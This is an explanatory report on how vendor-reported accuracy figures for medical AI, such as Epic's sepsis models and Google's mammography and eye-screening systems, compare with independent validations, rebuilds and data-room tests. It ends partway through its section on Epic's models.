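# How company-published medical AI results hold up under independent testing

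## What counts as an independent check of a medical AI result

Medical AI is software trained on past patient records, scans or text to estimate who is ill, who will soon become ill, or what a doctor should consider next. The companies that sell it publish figures for how well it works, and outside researchers sometimes measure the same thing and get a different figure. Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores more than 325 million patient records, reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its model for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the outside tests in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* and got 0.65.

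Epic's range is a company-reported result, meaning a performance or benefit figure that the developer produced or controlled. In an independent test, the investigators control the data, analysis and publication, and the developer neither employs nor pays them. If the two results differ, the company may have overstated how well its product works, or two honest groups may have measured different things in different people. The figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

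### What the numbers measure

Epic's figure is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every patient with the condition is paired with every patient without it, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the system gave the ill patient the higher score. With 50 ill patients among 1,000, there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the system scored the ill patient higher in 42,750 of them.

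Ward staff, though, act on alerts rather than pairs, and the system raises an alert when a score exceeds a set threshold. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and runs in two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

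| | Hospital with 50 ill patients | Hospital with 10 ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 8 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
| PPV | 30% | 7.5% |

The software is identical in both columns, but roughly one alert in three is for an ill patient at one hospital, compared with one in thirteen at the other. A buyer cannot work out the burden of false alarms from the AUROC, or from sensitivity and specificity, without also knowing how common the condition is locally.

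A second limitation of AUROC is that it depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients well and still estimate every risk far too high. Agreement between estimated risks and actual outcomes is called calibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. By the end of that period, its average estimated risk was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone who checked only AUROC would have concluded that the model was still performing well.

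### Kinds of check

Reproduction means re-running the original code on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers. This tests whether the published figure follows from the work behind it, but not how well the system works on other people. The National Academies, in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), expect the numbers to match almost exactly in many such cases, and name proprietary code and data as an obstacle.

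Where a company withholds its code or data, outsiders can try re-implementation, which means rebuilding the system from its published description. This tests whether the description is complete and whether the method, rather than some unmentioned detail, produced the result. Re-implementation is laborious and rare. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) lists only a handful of examples in machine learning, including a 2018 effort in which details such as the random seed changed how large an improvement seemed to be. If a rebuilt system falls short of the published result, the original claim may be wrong, or the rebuilders may have missed an unreported setting.

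Definitions of replicability differ. The National Academies reserve the term for studies that collect new data. The Association for Computing Machinery uses it when an independent group gets the same result with its own code, according to *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis*. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) divides replicability into technical, statistical and conceptual types. When a result is said to have "replicated," readers therefore need to check what the researchers did.

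External validation tests the finished, unchanged product on patients from places or times that the developer did not use, to learn whether it still works there. Internal validation uses patients from the same source as the development data and mostly catches overfitting, which is when a model has learned the quirks of its own sample. "Validated" on a product sheet can mean either. It can also mean only that the developer used a held-back slice of data to choose among model settings, a step that machine learning practitioners often call "validation", as Marconi and Cabitza (2025) point out in *Show and tell*. They found that 3.7% of machine learning articles in leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 reported an external validation, though their keyword search will have missed some.

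Van Calster and colleagues think one good external validation proves very little beyond the hospital and year in question, since patients, measurements and practice all vary. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* adds that most such studies use whatever data were convenient, which may not resemble the people the system is meant for. However, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a model developed with a large, representative sample and proper internal validation might not need an immediate external test, and journals that insist on one encourage meaningless exercises. That seems right for an openly documented academic model, but it is less helpful for a commercial product whose development data outsiders cannot inspect.

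Local tuning, which adjusts a system's parameters on one hospital's past data before use there, makes it less clear what counts as an independent check. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is tuned this way. A test at a hospital that has tuned the model measures the company's method together with that hospital's data, so the result applies less directly to other hospitals than a result for a fixed product would.

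In a side-by-side comparison, investigators run several products on the same patients and judge them against the same reference, so differences in patients or definitions cannot explain why one product scores above another. The ranking may not hold for other patients, however, and even the best product may not be good enough to use. Tests on simulated cases, which are common for chatbots, hold more constant because investigators write or select the cases and give every system and doctor the same problem. These tests are less like a real consultation.

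A randomized trial tests whether using an AI system changes outcomes by randomly assigning patients or clinics to care with or without it and comparing the results. It may measure patient outcomes, such as death, treatment failure or a cancer that screening missed, or surrogate outcomes that stand in for them, such as accuracy or fewer documented errors. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) applies a six-level scale used by radiology researchers. From lowest to highest, the levels are technical feasibility, stand-alone accuracy, effect on the doctor's diagnosis, effect on treatment, patient outcomes and costs to society. The choice of outcome matters a great deal because success at one level does not guarantee success at a higher one. For example, an accurate alert changes nothing if the staff had already noticed the problem.

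### Degrees of independence

A test can be independent of companies in some ways but not others. Employment is the easiest to check because journals print authors' affiliations. Finding financial ties takes more reading. *Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, a test of stroke-detection software, discloses that one author co-founded and owns stock in Avicenna.AI, an imaging AI company, and is a paid consultant for Canon Medical. These ties don't prove bias, but they mean the test is not fully independent.

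Independence also depends on who holds the data. In its January 2026 recommendations, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE (2026)) asks that when academic and company authors work together, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. A company can meet this modest requirement while keeping the data on its own servers. With software inside hospital record systems, the vendor often owns the model but the hospital owns the records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model across the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, storing its scores where no clinician saw them, and then extracted and analyzed data from 198,494 visits themselves. Epic had fixed the model's design and inputs, and the hospitals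 controlled nearly everything else.

Readers can almost never see whether a company had the right to stop publication. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined archived protocols of randomized trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the industry partner the right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. The researchers combined these very different powers because the wording was so often unclear. The journal editors of the ICMJE distinguish them in *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, which allows a sponsor 30 to 60 days to review a paper so that it can file patents, but does not allow it to obstruct publication of the full results.

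Kasenda and colleagues also found 25 cases in which the published paper suggested that the authors had been free to publish, and in 18 of those the protocol documented a restriction. The trials are old, and software contracts may differ. Still, Antonissen and colleagues, like others who have surveyed such studies, had to judge whether a study was independent of the vendor from its author list, funding and disclosures, none of which reliably shows whether the vendor could veto publication. Their estimate that 45% of the newer radiology papers were independent is therefore probably too high.

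In the United States, federal rules give users of record-system software some protection when they discuss it publicly. Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, a developer of certified health software may not restrict what people say about its usability, its security or users' experiences with it. Measured accuracy is not on that list, and developers may still restrict disclosure of parts of the product that users do not see, or of knowledge gained solely in pre-market testing. It is unclear from the text how far the rule protects a hospital that wants to publish a poor AUROC.

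### Why an outside number can be lower

A model can score much lower in outside data just because the patients are different. When the people in a sample are similar, their risks are too, which makes them harder for any model to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the developers' data to 0.64 in outside data. The outside data came from clinical trials with fairly uniform participants. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the outside figure to 0.68, so differences between patients explained only about a third of the drop.

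The Massachusetts data show the same effect within a single test. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits and 0.75 among people admitted from the emergency department. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below someone who is gravely ill. A company could report one of these figures and a hospital the other, both in good faith.

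The result also depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis. They got 0.94 with the definition behind Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 with the one researchers favor, and 0.85 with the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. It also matters whether the test evaluates each visit or each score. The 0.89 counts each visit once, but the figure was 0.84 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours.

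Thresholds affect sensitivity, specificity and PPV. Patel and colleagues compare two tests of Epic's mortality risk index, both with the alert set at 45. Sensitivity was 63% and specificity 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, compared with 23% and 98% among people aged 65 or older in the general population. The researchers also list thresholds among the possible reasons for Epic's AUROC gaps, but this cannot be right because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, as they say a few paragraphs later.

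Hospitals can also run different versions of the same software. Epic's first sepsis model was a regression with fixed coefficients. The second, from November 2022, is a different kind of model that each hospital trains locally. Epic reported 125 organizations using the first and 78 using the second as of May 2025, so a test of the first version was out of date for only some hospitals.

Other reasons count against the claim itself. The developer may have tested the product on data that make it look better than it is, such as data from a few sites much like those where it was trained. Information about the outcome may also leak into the inputs, so that the system partly repeats what clinicians already know. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases of similar age, sex, weight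 and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched cases on the type of scanner, the urgency of the order and other hospital routines, it fell to 0.52, which is about chance. The model had mostly learned how hospitals handle people with suspected fractures.

Sepsis models can have the same problem, because a doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and the order enters the record. In the Massachusetts study, counting only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Counting only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower it under the same definition, so the size of the effect depends on which clinical action is taken as a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

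It is not always clear whether the reason two results differ is innocent. Epic developed its first sepsis model on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the University of Michigan researchers who tested the model, said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides define sepsis differently. He also called Epic's definition imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. Both remarks can be true, but the second should matter more to a hospital that wants early warning.

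A weak comparator, the standard a system is measured against, inflates a claim of superiority without changing the system's own score. For example, a chatbot that beats doctors who aren't allowed to look anything up can lose its lead once they have their usual reference materials. Selective reporting is harder to detect from outside because the missing tests were never published. It can also distort the outside evidence. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers with unfavorable results may be less likely to publish them, which would make the pooled figures in their own study too high and the real gaps wider than they appear.

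### Why an outside number can be higher

The same mechanisms can also raise a model's score in outside tests. Ranking patients by risk is easier at a hospital with a more varied mix of patients, and local tuning or a newer version can raise the score further. Epic's own data give a pooled AUROC of 0.80 for its deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death on the ward. Outside tests give a pooled AUROC of 0.79, so that claim held up. Results varied widely between hospitals, from 0.72 to 0.85 among seven in the Yale New Haven system. For readmission, Epic stated 0.73, and one Duke hospital measured 0.76.

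High results from independent tests need the same scrutiny as high results from companies. Independent investigators who use a lenient outcome definition, or count scores recorded after treatment began, will inflate the result even without a commercial motive. Small samples can also produce results that are too high or too low by chance. Van Calster and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. One outside test of the readmission model, in 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, had about 94 readmissions. The model's AUROC in that test was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.58). This is weak evidence about the model in general, but it would be useful to a clinic treating the same kind of patients.

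## Withheld code and data, and attempts to rebuild the models

In January 2020, *Nature* published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, in which Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported that their software read mammograms more accurately than radiologists. They released neither the training code nor the trained software, and outsiders could get only part of the data. That October, *Nature* printed a critique by researchers at other institutions, together with Google's reply. The exchange covers many of the reasons companies give for withholding material, which vary widely in quality.

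### The dispute over Google's mammography paper

McKinney and colleagues ran the system on past mammograms from 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States, and compared its decisions with the ones radiologists had made at the time. In the American data, its false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' and its false negative rate was 9.4 points lower, or about nine more cancers found for every 100 women with cancer. In Britain, where two radiologists read each mammogram, the system's false positive and false negative rates were 1.2 and 2.7 points lower than the first radiologist's. In a separate comparison, six radiologists read 500 of the American cases, and the system's AUROC was 0.115 higher than their average. A simulation of British practice suggested that the system could take over 88% of the second radiologist's work without a meaningful loss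 of accuracy. Google built the system and funded the study, so all of these results are company-reported. The study used only past records and did not affect any woman's care.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that outsiders could not check these numbers, though they did not dispute any of them. Their most specific complaint was about training settings. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters in many small steps, and its developers decide in advance how large the steps are, how they shrink over time, how many images each step uses and when training stops. Google's system combined three networks, and Google's paper omitted four such settings for each of two networks. It also omitted the settings for augmentation, in which software randomly alters the training images to give a network more variety.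 These alterations can change performance considerably, so anyone who guessed at the settings when rebuilding the system might end up with a noticeably different model.

The critics suggested ways Google could have been more open without releasing everything. It could have published the code and documentation, even if the code would not run elsewhere, or shown how to train the model on a small public dataset. It could also have shared the trained model, or at least the model's predictions alongside the correct answers. If the images had to stay closed, the critics wanted a few highly trained independent investigators to be able to see them and verify the analysis. They called the paper, as published, a "promotion of a closed technology".

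A press release for the critique, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *A call for greater transparency, reproducibility in use of artificial intelligence* (2020), stated that outside researchers had been unable to reproduce the findings, but the critique describes no attempt to do so. Its evidence is about what the paper left out, which cannot show whether the error reductions were real. Both sides had financial interests. Some of the critics advised or held shares in other companies, including Altis Labs and Onc.AI, and everyone who signed Google's reply was a Google employee who held its stock.

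Google's reply to Haibe-Kains and colleagues was largely convincing about the data. The British images came from OPTIMAM, a database that Google had helped fund and that any researcher can apply to use. Another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing them with Google as a trusted party, and Google had no right to pass them on. As a result, outsiders can't get the American images, which are behind the larger of the claimed gains.

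Patient privacy justifies withholding images but not training code, which contains no patient records. The requested predictions and correct answers fall somewhere in between. A list of scores and diagnoses, with no images or names, would have let any statistician recompute the AUROC and the error rates. McKinney and colleagues answered only that they were cautious about sharing anything derived from patient data, even after removing identifying details. The hospital may have objected to sharing such a list, but McKinney and colleagues did not say that it had.

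Google's weakest argument for withholding its code is the one in the original paper, that the code depended heavily on in-house tools, infrastructure and hardware. The reply added that Google had already made public the components behind most of the system, and that the remaining code mostly moved data around and coordinated computers, so it would be of little use to outsiders. But outsiders can still read code that they cannot run. McKinney and colleagues had also said that their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public tools, but later conceded that it lacked some of the settings. Training code ordinarily contains those settings, so releasing it would probably have filled the gap without anyone having to ask.

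Google gave other reasons for not releasing the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and a publicly released model could end up in clinics without regulatory review. Legal liability was also unsettled. A model's parameters can also reveal something about the patients in its training data. To reduce that risk, the critics had proposed differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. But it usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and a model retrained that way would no longer be the one in the paper. These are good reasons not to post the model publicly, but they don't address the critics' fallback request to let a few investigators verify the analysis, which would put no software into a clinic.

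McKinney and colleagues also gave the commercial reason that medical technology has to remain a "sustainable venture", and suggested drugs and medical hardware as parallels. The drug parallel gives their case little support, because a drug's patent discloses its formula and independent researchers can test the drug once it is on sale.

Google responded to the critique by publishing an addendum with the missing training settings and more detail on augmentation, but it withheld the training code and the trained model. A skilled team could use the addendum and the British images to try to rebuild the model. Later tests of Google's mammography system instead measured the finished software's performance on other mammograms, which doesn't require the training code.

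### Rules and rates of sharing

*Nature*'s rules left room for what Google did. The journal's reporting form, attached to the critique by Haibe-Kains and colleagues, requires a statement on whether the data are available, including any restrictions. Authors must give editors and reviewers any new custom software that is central to the research, but the form only encourages them to deposit it publicly. If they don't, readers have to rely on reviewers to have checked it. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, also asks authors to state whether their data and code are available but does not require them to release either.

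Haibe-Kains and colleagues report that 20% of biomedical papers made their raw data openly available, up from under 1% in the early 2000s. The 20% comes from a survey of papers from 2015 to 2017 across all biomedical research, so it is a poor guide to medical AI now. Their comparison with genomics is more useful. Genomics researchers also handle sensitive records and complicated software, but they have shared both for decades because the guidelines are detailed and journals enforce them. This suggests that weak rules explain the low rates elsewhere at least as much as the sensitivity of the data does.

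The 2026 article *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* extends the complaint to consumer devices, using the example of a model that predicts a person's age from Apple Watch data. Substitute data is likely to be harder to find for such devices than for X-rays. An outside team would need recordings from the same kind of sensor, from enough people of known age to train a comparable model. The age predictions themselves would be easy to check if the company let people see them. If a company also claimed that a predicted age above the true one is a sign of poor health, checking that would require years of medical follow-up on the same people.

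### Rebuilding Google's eye model

In 2016, Google researchers reported in *JAMA* that a neural network could detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They developed it on 118,419 images from EyePACS, an American source of eye-screening photographs, and from three hospitals in India. Its AUROC was 0.99 both on a test set of 9,963 newer EyePACS images and on Messidor-2, a public benchmark of 1,748 images.

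Mike Voets, Kajsa Møllersen and Lars Ailo Bongo at the Arctic University of Norway tried to rebuild Google's model without its code or training images. *Reproduction study using public data* (Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, 2019) reports that they used the same network design and the same kind of pretraining on everyday photographs as Google, and also averaged the predictions of ten networks. They trained and tuned the networks on 57,146 images from a different EyePACS set, which the competition website Kaggle had made public, and tested them on 8,790 images from that set and on Messidor-2. In this report's terms the work is a re-implementation, although its title calls it a reproduction and an earlier draft, *Replication study* (Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, 2018), calls it a replication.

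The two versions give different results, and the draft shows how much one undescribed step mattered. Google did not specify in its paper how it converted each pixel's brightness into numbers for the network, so Voets and colleagues tried three common methods.

| Model | AUROC on EyePACS images | AUROC on Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Rebuild, 2018, pixels scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
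| Rebuild, 2018, pixels standardized image by image | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Rebuild, 2018, pixels scaled from −1 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Rebuild, 2019 | 0.951 | 0.853 |

Changing only the scaling raised the AUROC on the EyePACS images from 0.86 to 0.94, a larger difference than the gap that remained between the best 2018 version and Google's figure. A reader who saw only the worst of the three attempts would have judged Google's claim much more harshly because of a scaling choice unrelated to Google's accuracy.

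Even the best rebuild would have been a far worse screening tool than Google's model. At the threshold each team set to favor sensitivity, Google's model had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.9% on Messidor-2, against 81.8% and 71.2% for the 2019 rebuild. At these rates, among 1,000 people of whom 100 have the condition, Google's model would miss about 4 cases and raise about 55 false alarms, while the rebuild would miss about 18 cases and raise about 259 false alarms.

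Voets and colleagues list four possible reasons. Their images had only one grade each, whereas ophthalmologists had regraded Google's several times. Google may have tuned its settings better for its own data. The original study may contain errors. Voets and colleagues may also have misread the method and made a mistake themselves. They write that they cannot know which was responsible.

In the 2018 version, Voets and colleagues gave the most likely cause as an "insufficient level of detail in the method description". In the 2019 version, they pointed instead to the different data and the single grades. Between the two versions, they had corresponded with members of the original team, who offered their own explanations. The most important was that a network trained on images from a single source can fit that source's cameras and patients too closely. The original team said its past experiments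 had shown that this could change the AUROC by as much as 10%.

Differences in the Messidor-2 grades are another possible explanation. Google had graded each image, but Voets and colleagues had only one grade per patient, based on the worse eye. If a patient has one healthy eye and one damaged eye, the photograph of the healthy eye is labelled "diseased", and a network that correctly classifies it as healthy is marked wrong. This could account for some of the unusually large shortfall on Messidor-2, but not for the gap on the Kaggle images.

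The original team's explanations are plausible, and they give a buyer information that the 2016 paper alone does not. If training on images from a single source can lower performance that much, then the 0.99 depended heavily on a large, varied collection of carefully graded images that few others had. Following the published method with public images did not produce a comparable tool.

### What a failed rebuild can show

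Voets and colleagues explain in their 2018 draft that if rebuilders have the original data, do their own work correctly and still get a different result, the fault lies in the original paper's description. Without the original data, the difference may come from either the description or the data, and rebuilders cannot separate the two. The result would also look the same if the original claim was wrong.

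A failed rebuild can be weak evidence against a company's figure, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an informed reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the figure is right. Without the original code and data, a rebuild might fall short 60% of the time if the figure is right and 95% of the time if it is wrong. One failed rebuild would then lower the chance that the figure is right only from 80% to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.19), or about 72%. If the rebuilders had the code and data, a rebuild might fall short only 5% of the time when the figure is right, and still 95% of the time when it is wrong. One failure would then lower the chance to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%.

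A successful rebuild is much more informative. With the first set of numbers, it would raise the chance that the figure is right from 80% to about 97%, because a wrong figure would rarely reappear by accident. Withholding code and data therefore protects a company, because it makes a failed rebuild nearly meaningless, though it also makes a successful one less likely. Re-implementations of Microsoft's diagnostic system have the same ambiguity.

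Voets and colleagues did not think they had refuted the 2016 paper's main finding, that neural networks can detect diabetic retinopathy, because other groups had shown this with other systems and data. American regulators had approved one such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. The doubt concerns the narrower claim that this method reaches 0.99, and only Google's data and code could settle that.

### Rebuilding DeepMind's kidney model

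Rebuilding a model can still be useful when the aim is to learn where a method goes wrong rather than to match its published results. In 2019, Google's subsidiary DeepMind described a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The model was developed on the records of more than 700,000 patients of the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for American veterans. About 94% of the patients were men. DeepMind reported that the model predicted 55.8% of the kidney injuries that occurred in hospital, with two false alerts for every correct one.

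Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan rebuilt key parts of the model in 2022. According to the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, they trained and tested their version on 278,813 hospital stays at 118 VA hospitals and on 165,359 stays at Michigan's own hospitals. Their version combined 160 decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions about a patient, whereas DeepMind had used a neural network. The results therefore show how a model built for the same purpose on very similar patients performs, but not how DeepMind's own software would have performed in Michigan.

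The rebuilt model performed worse for women than for men in both health systems. DeepMind had already disclosed part of this. Its 2019 paper, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, reported that women made up 6.38% of the patients and that the model performed less well for them. That finding covered only the earlier stages of kidney injury, while the Michigan team found problems at the later stages too.

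Cao and colleagues tested whether the gap between men and women arose because the model was trained on too few women. They added ten more trees, trained on Michigan's more balanced mix of patients. At Michigan, the extended model did better overall and the gap narrowed, but among VA patients the gap widened. When they matched women at the two systems on their characteristics, the model still performed differently for the two groups. The University of Michigan account suggests that the likely cause is a difference in how the VA treats men and women, which affects what ends up in the record.

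Adding data reduced the model's bias at the hospital that supplied the data but backfired at the other system, even though the model was identical in both places. A hospital that reads that a developer has fixed a model's bias this way would still need to check the model on its own female patients. The same weakness also appeared in two different kinds of model, which makes it less likely that DeepMind's choice of a neural network caused it.

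### Checking without release

A company can let outsiders test its claims without publishing its code, model or data, for example by hosting the model on its own computers and letting researchers send cases to it. This is enough for an external validation, since the researchers choose the patients, hold the correct answers and can examine groups such as women or older people separately. It doesn't show how the company arrived at its published figure. The researchers also can't easily tell whether the hosted model is the version in the paper, or whether the company changed it partway through the test. They can ask for a version number and resend some cases at the end.

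When a company hosts its model, patient records leave the hospital and the company sees the test cases. Running the software inside the hospital avoids both problems. Dutta and colleagues did this with the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023) tested Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, in a secure data room, a closed computer system where people can analyze records but not take them away. The records came from women aged 50 to 70 who had attended routine screening in Scotland. The vendor ran Mia inside the system and supplied its scores and decision thresholds, but had no access to the clinical outcomes, so it could not adjust the scores to fit them. The vendor also did not have to hand over its software.

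The arrangement exposed a problem with Mia, whose performance varied in the first run. Nobody had previously evaluated it on the Hologic machines that took these images. The researchers then gave the vendor a separate dataset to recalibrate the thresholds. A hospital that skips this local tuning should not expect to match the later results.

A data room can also let outsiders come in and re-run a company's original code on its original data, a true reproduction that hosted models and sealed tests do not permit. This might have resolved the dispute over Google's American mammograms, because the hospital system that owned the images could have admitted a few investigators without letting any image leave. But investigators cannot see what the company never put in the room, such as results from a hospital where the system did badly. Whoever runs the room usually also checks what leaves it, so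 investigators need a written right to publish.

With a sealed test set, a third party collects cases, keeps the answers secret and scores the systems companies submit. If the cases are new, the company cannot have trained on them. Such prior exposure is a particular worry with chatbots, which are trained on much of the internet. But the secret answers can still be wrong. The grades on Messidor-2 would have misled testers just as much if they had been kept secret.

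Sealed sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a company submits 20 equally good versions of its system, and chance moves each AUROC by a typical 0.02 in either direction. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score on average almost 0.04 above its true level, and the company will want to advertise that one. Limiting the number of submissions and publishing every score would remove most of this advantage. Even then, a sealed set tests only the conditions it contains. If its mammograms had all come from machines that Mia's developers already knew, Mia could have scored well and the trouble with the Hologic images would have gone unnoticed.

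## Outside tests of hospital prediction software

A hospital that runs a prediction model inside its own record system already has the score the software gave each patient and a record of what happened to that patient afterwards, which is most of what researchers need for an outside test. The developer doesn't have to release any code. This is one reason researchers have tested Epic's models so often. In those tests, one of Epic's claims failed badly, but a successor product did about as well as Epic said it would.

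### The first sepsis model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff. By 2021, Epic said 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model. Epic's own documents report an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

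Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked that figure on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and got 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At the hospital's own alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the flags, 843 (12%) were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15, which does not fit the study's own counts.) If staff had re-examined patients every time the score crossed the threshold, they would have needed 109 examinations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

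An alert helps most when clinicians would otherwise have been slow to treat the patient. Epic's model flagged 183 patients who did not get antibiotics in time. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers as calling this 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Of the 1,709 cases the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 that both the model and the clinicians were late to catch. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 860 patients who were treated late, or roughly one in five. That is slightly better than most accounts suggest, but still poor for a product meant to give early warning.

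### Billing codes and antibiotic orders

Epic's billing-code definition of sepsis may account for part of the gap because, as Karandeep Singh pointed out, departments and hospitals bill differently. If the definition explains much of the gap, outsiders who use a similar one should get a figure like Epic's. In a 2023 study cited by Dutta and colleagues, Cull and colleagues identified sepsis by diagnostic codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. This is only one study, but it suggests that Epic's figure fairly measured how well the software predicted sepsis as defined by billing codes, which hospitals had little reason to want to know.

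A second problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by ordering antibiotics, and then get an alert. Researchers call this label leakage.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis, namely orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, each time excluding more of the later scores.

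| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores the model gave after sepsis was established, so it has no clinical meaning. The 0.62 agrees with the earlier Michigan result. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of the four treatments or tests before the patient met the criteria. When scores given after those orders are excluded, the model does no better than chance.

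Leakage explains only part of that last drop. Prediction is harder for any model early in a stay because the record contains less information. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders at the first sign of recognition, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. So perhaps three fifths of Epic's loss came from predicting earlier, and the rest from relying on what clinicians had already done. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

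The same weakness appeared in Houston, where two county emergency departments ran the model through 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits and found that the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% for sepsis within the next six hours. When the model alerted on patients who had sepsis, half of the alerts came after they had already met the definition, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis, which would tend to make the model look better.

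Results also varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patel and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. The AUROCs at all nine hospitals were below Epic's range.

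### Epic's reply in 2021

In response to the Michigan study, an Epic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. The spokesperson also said the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

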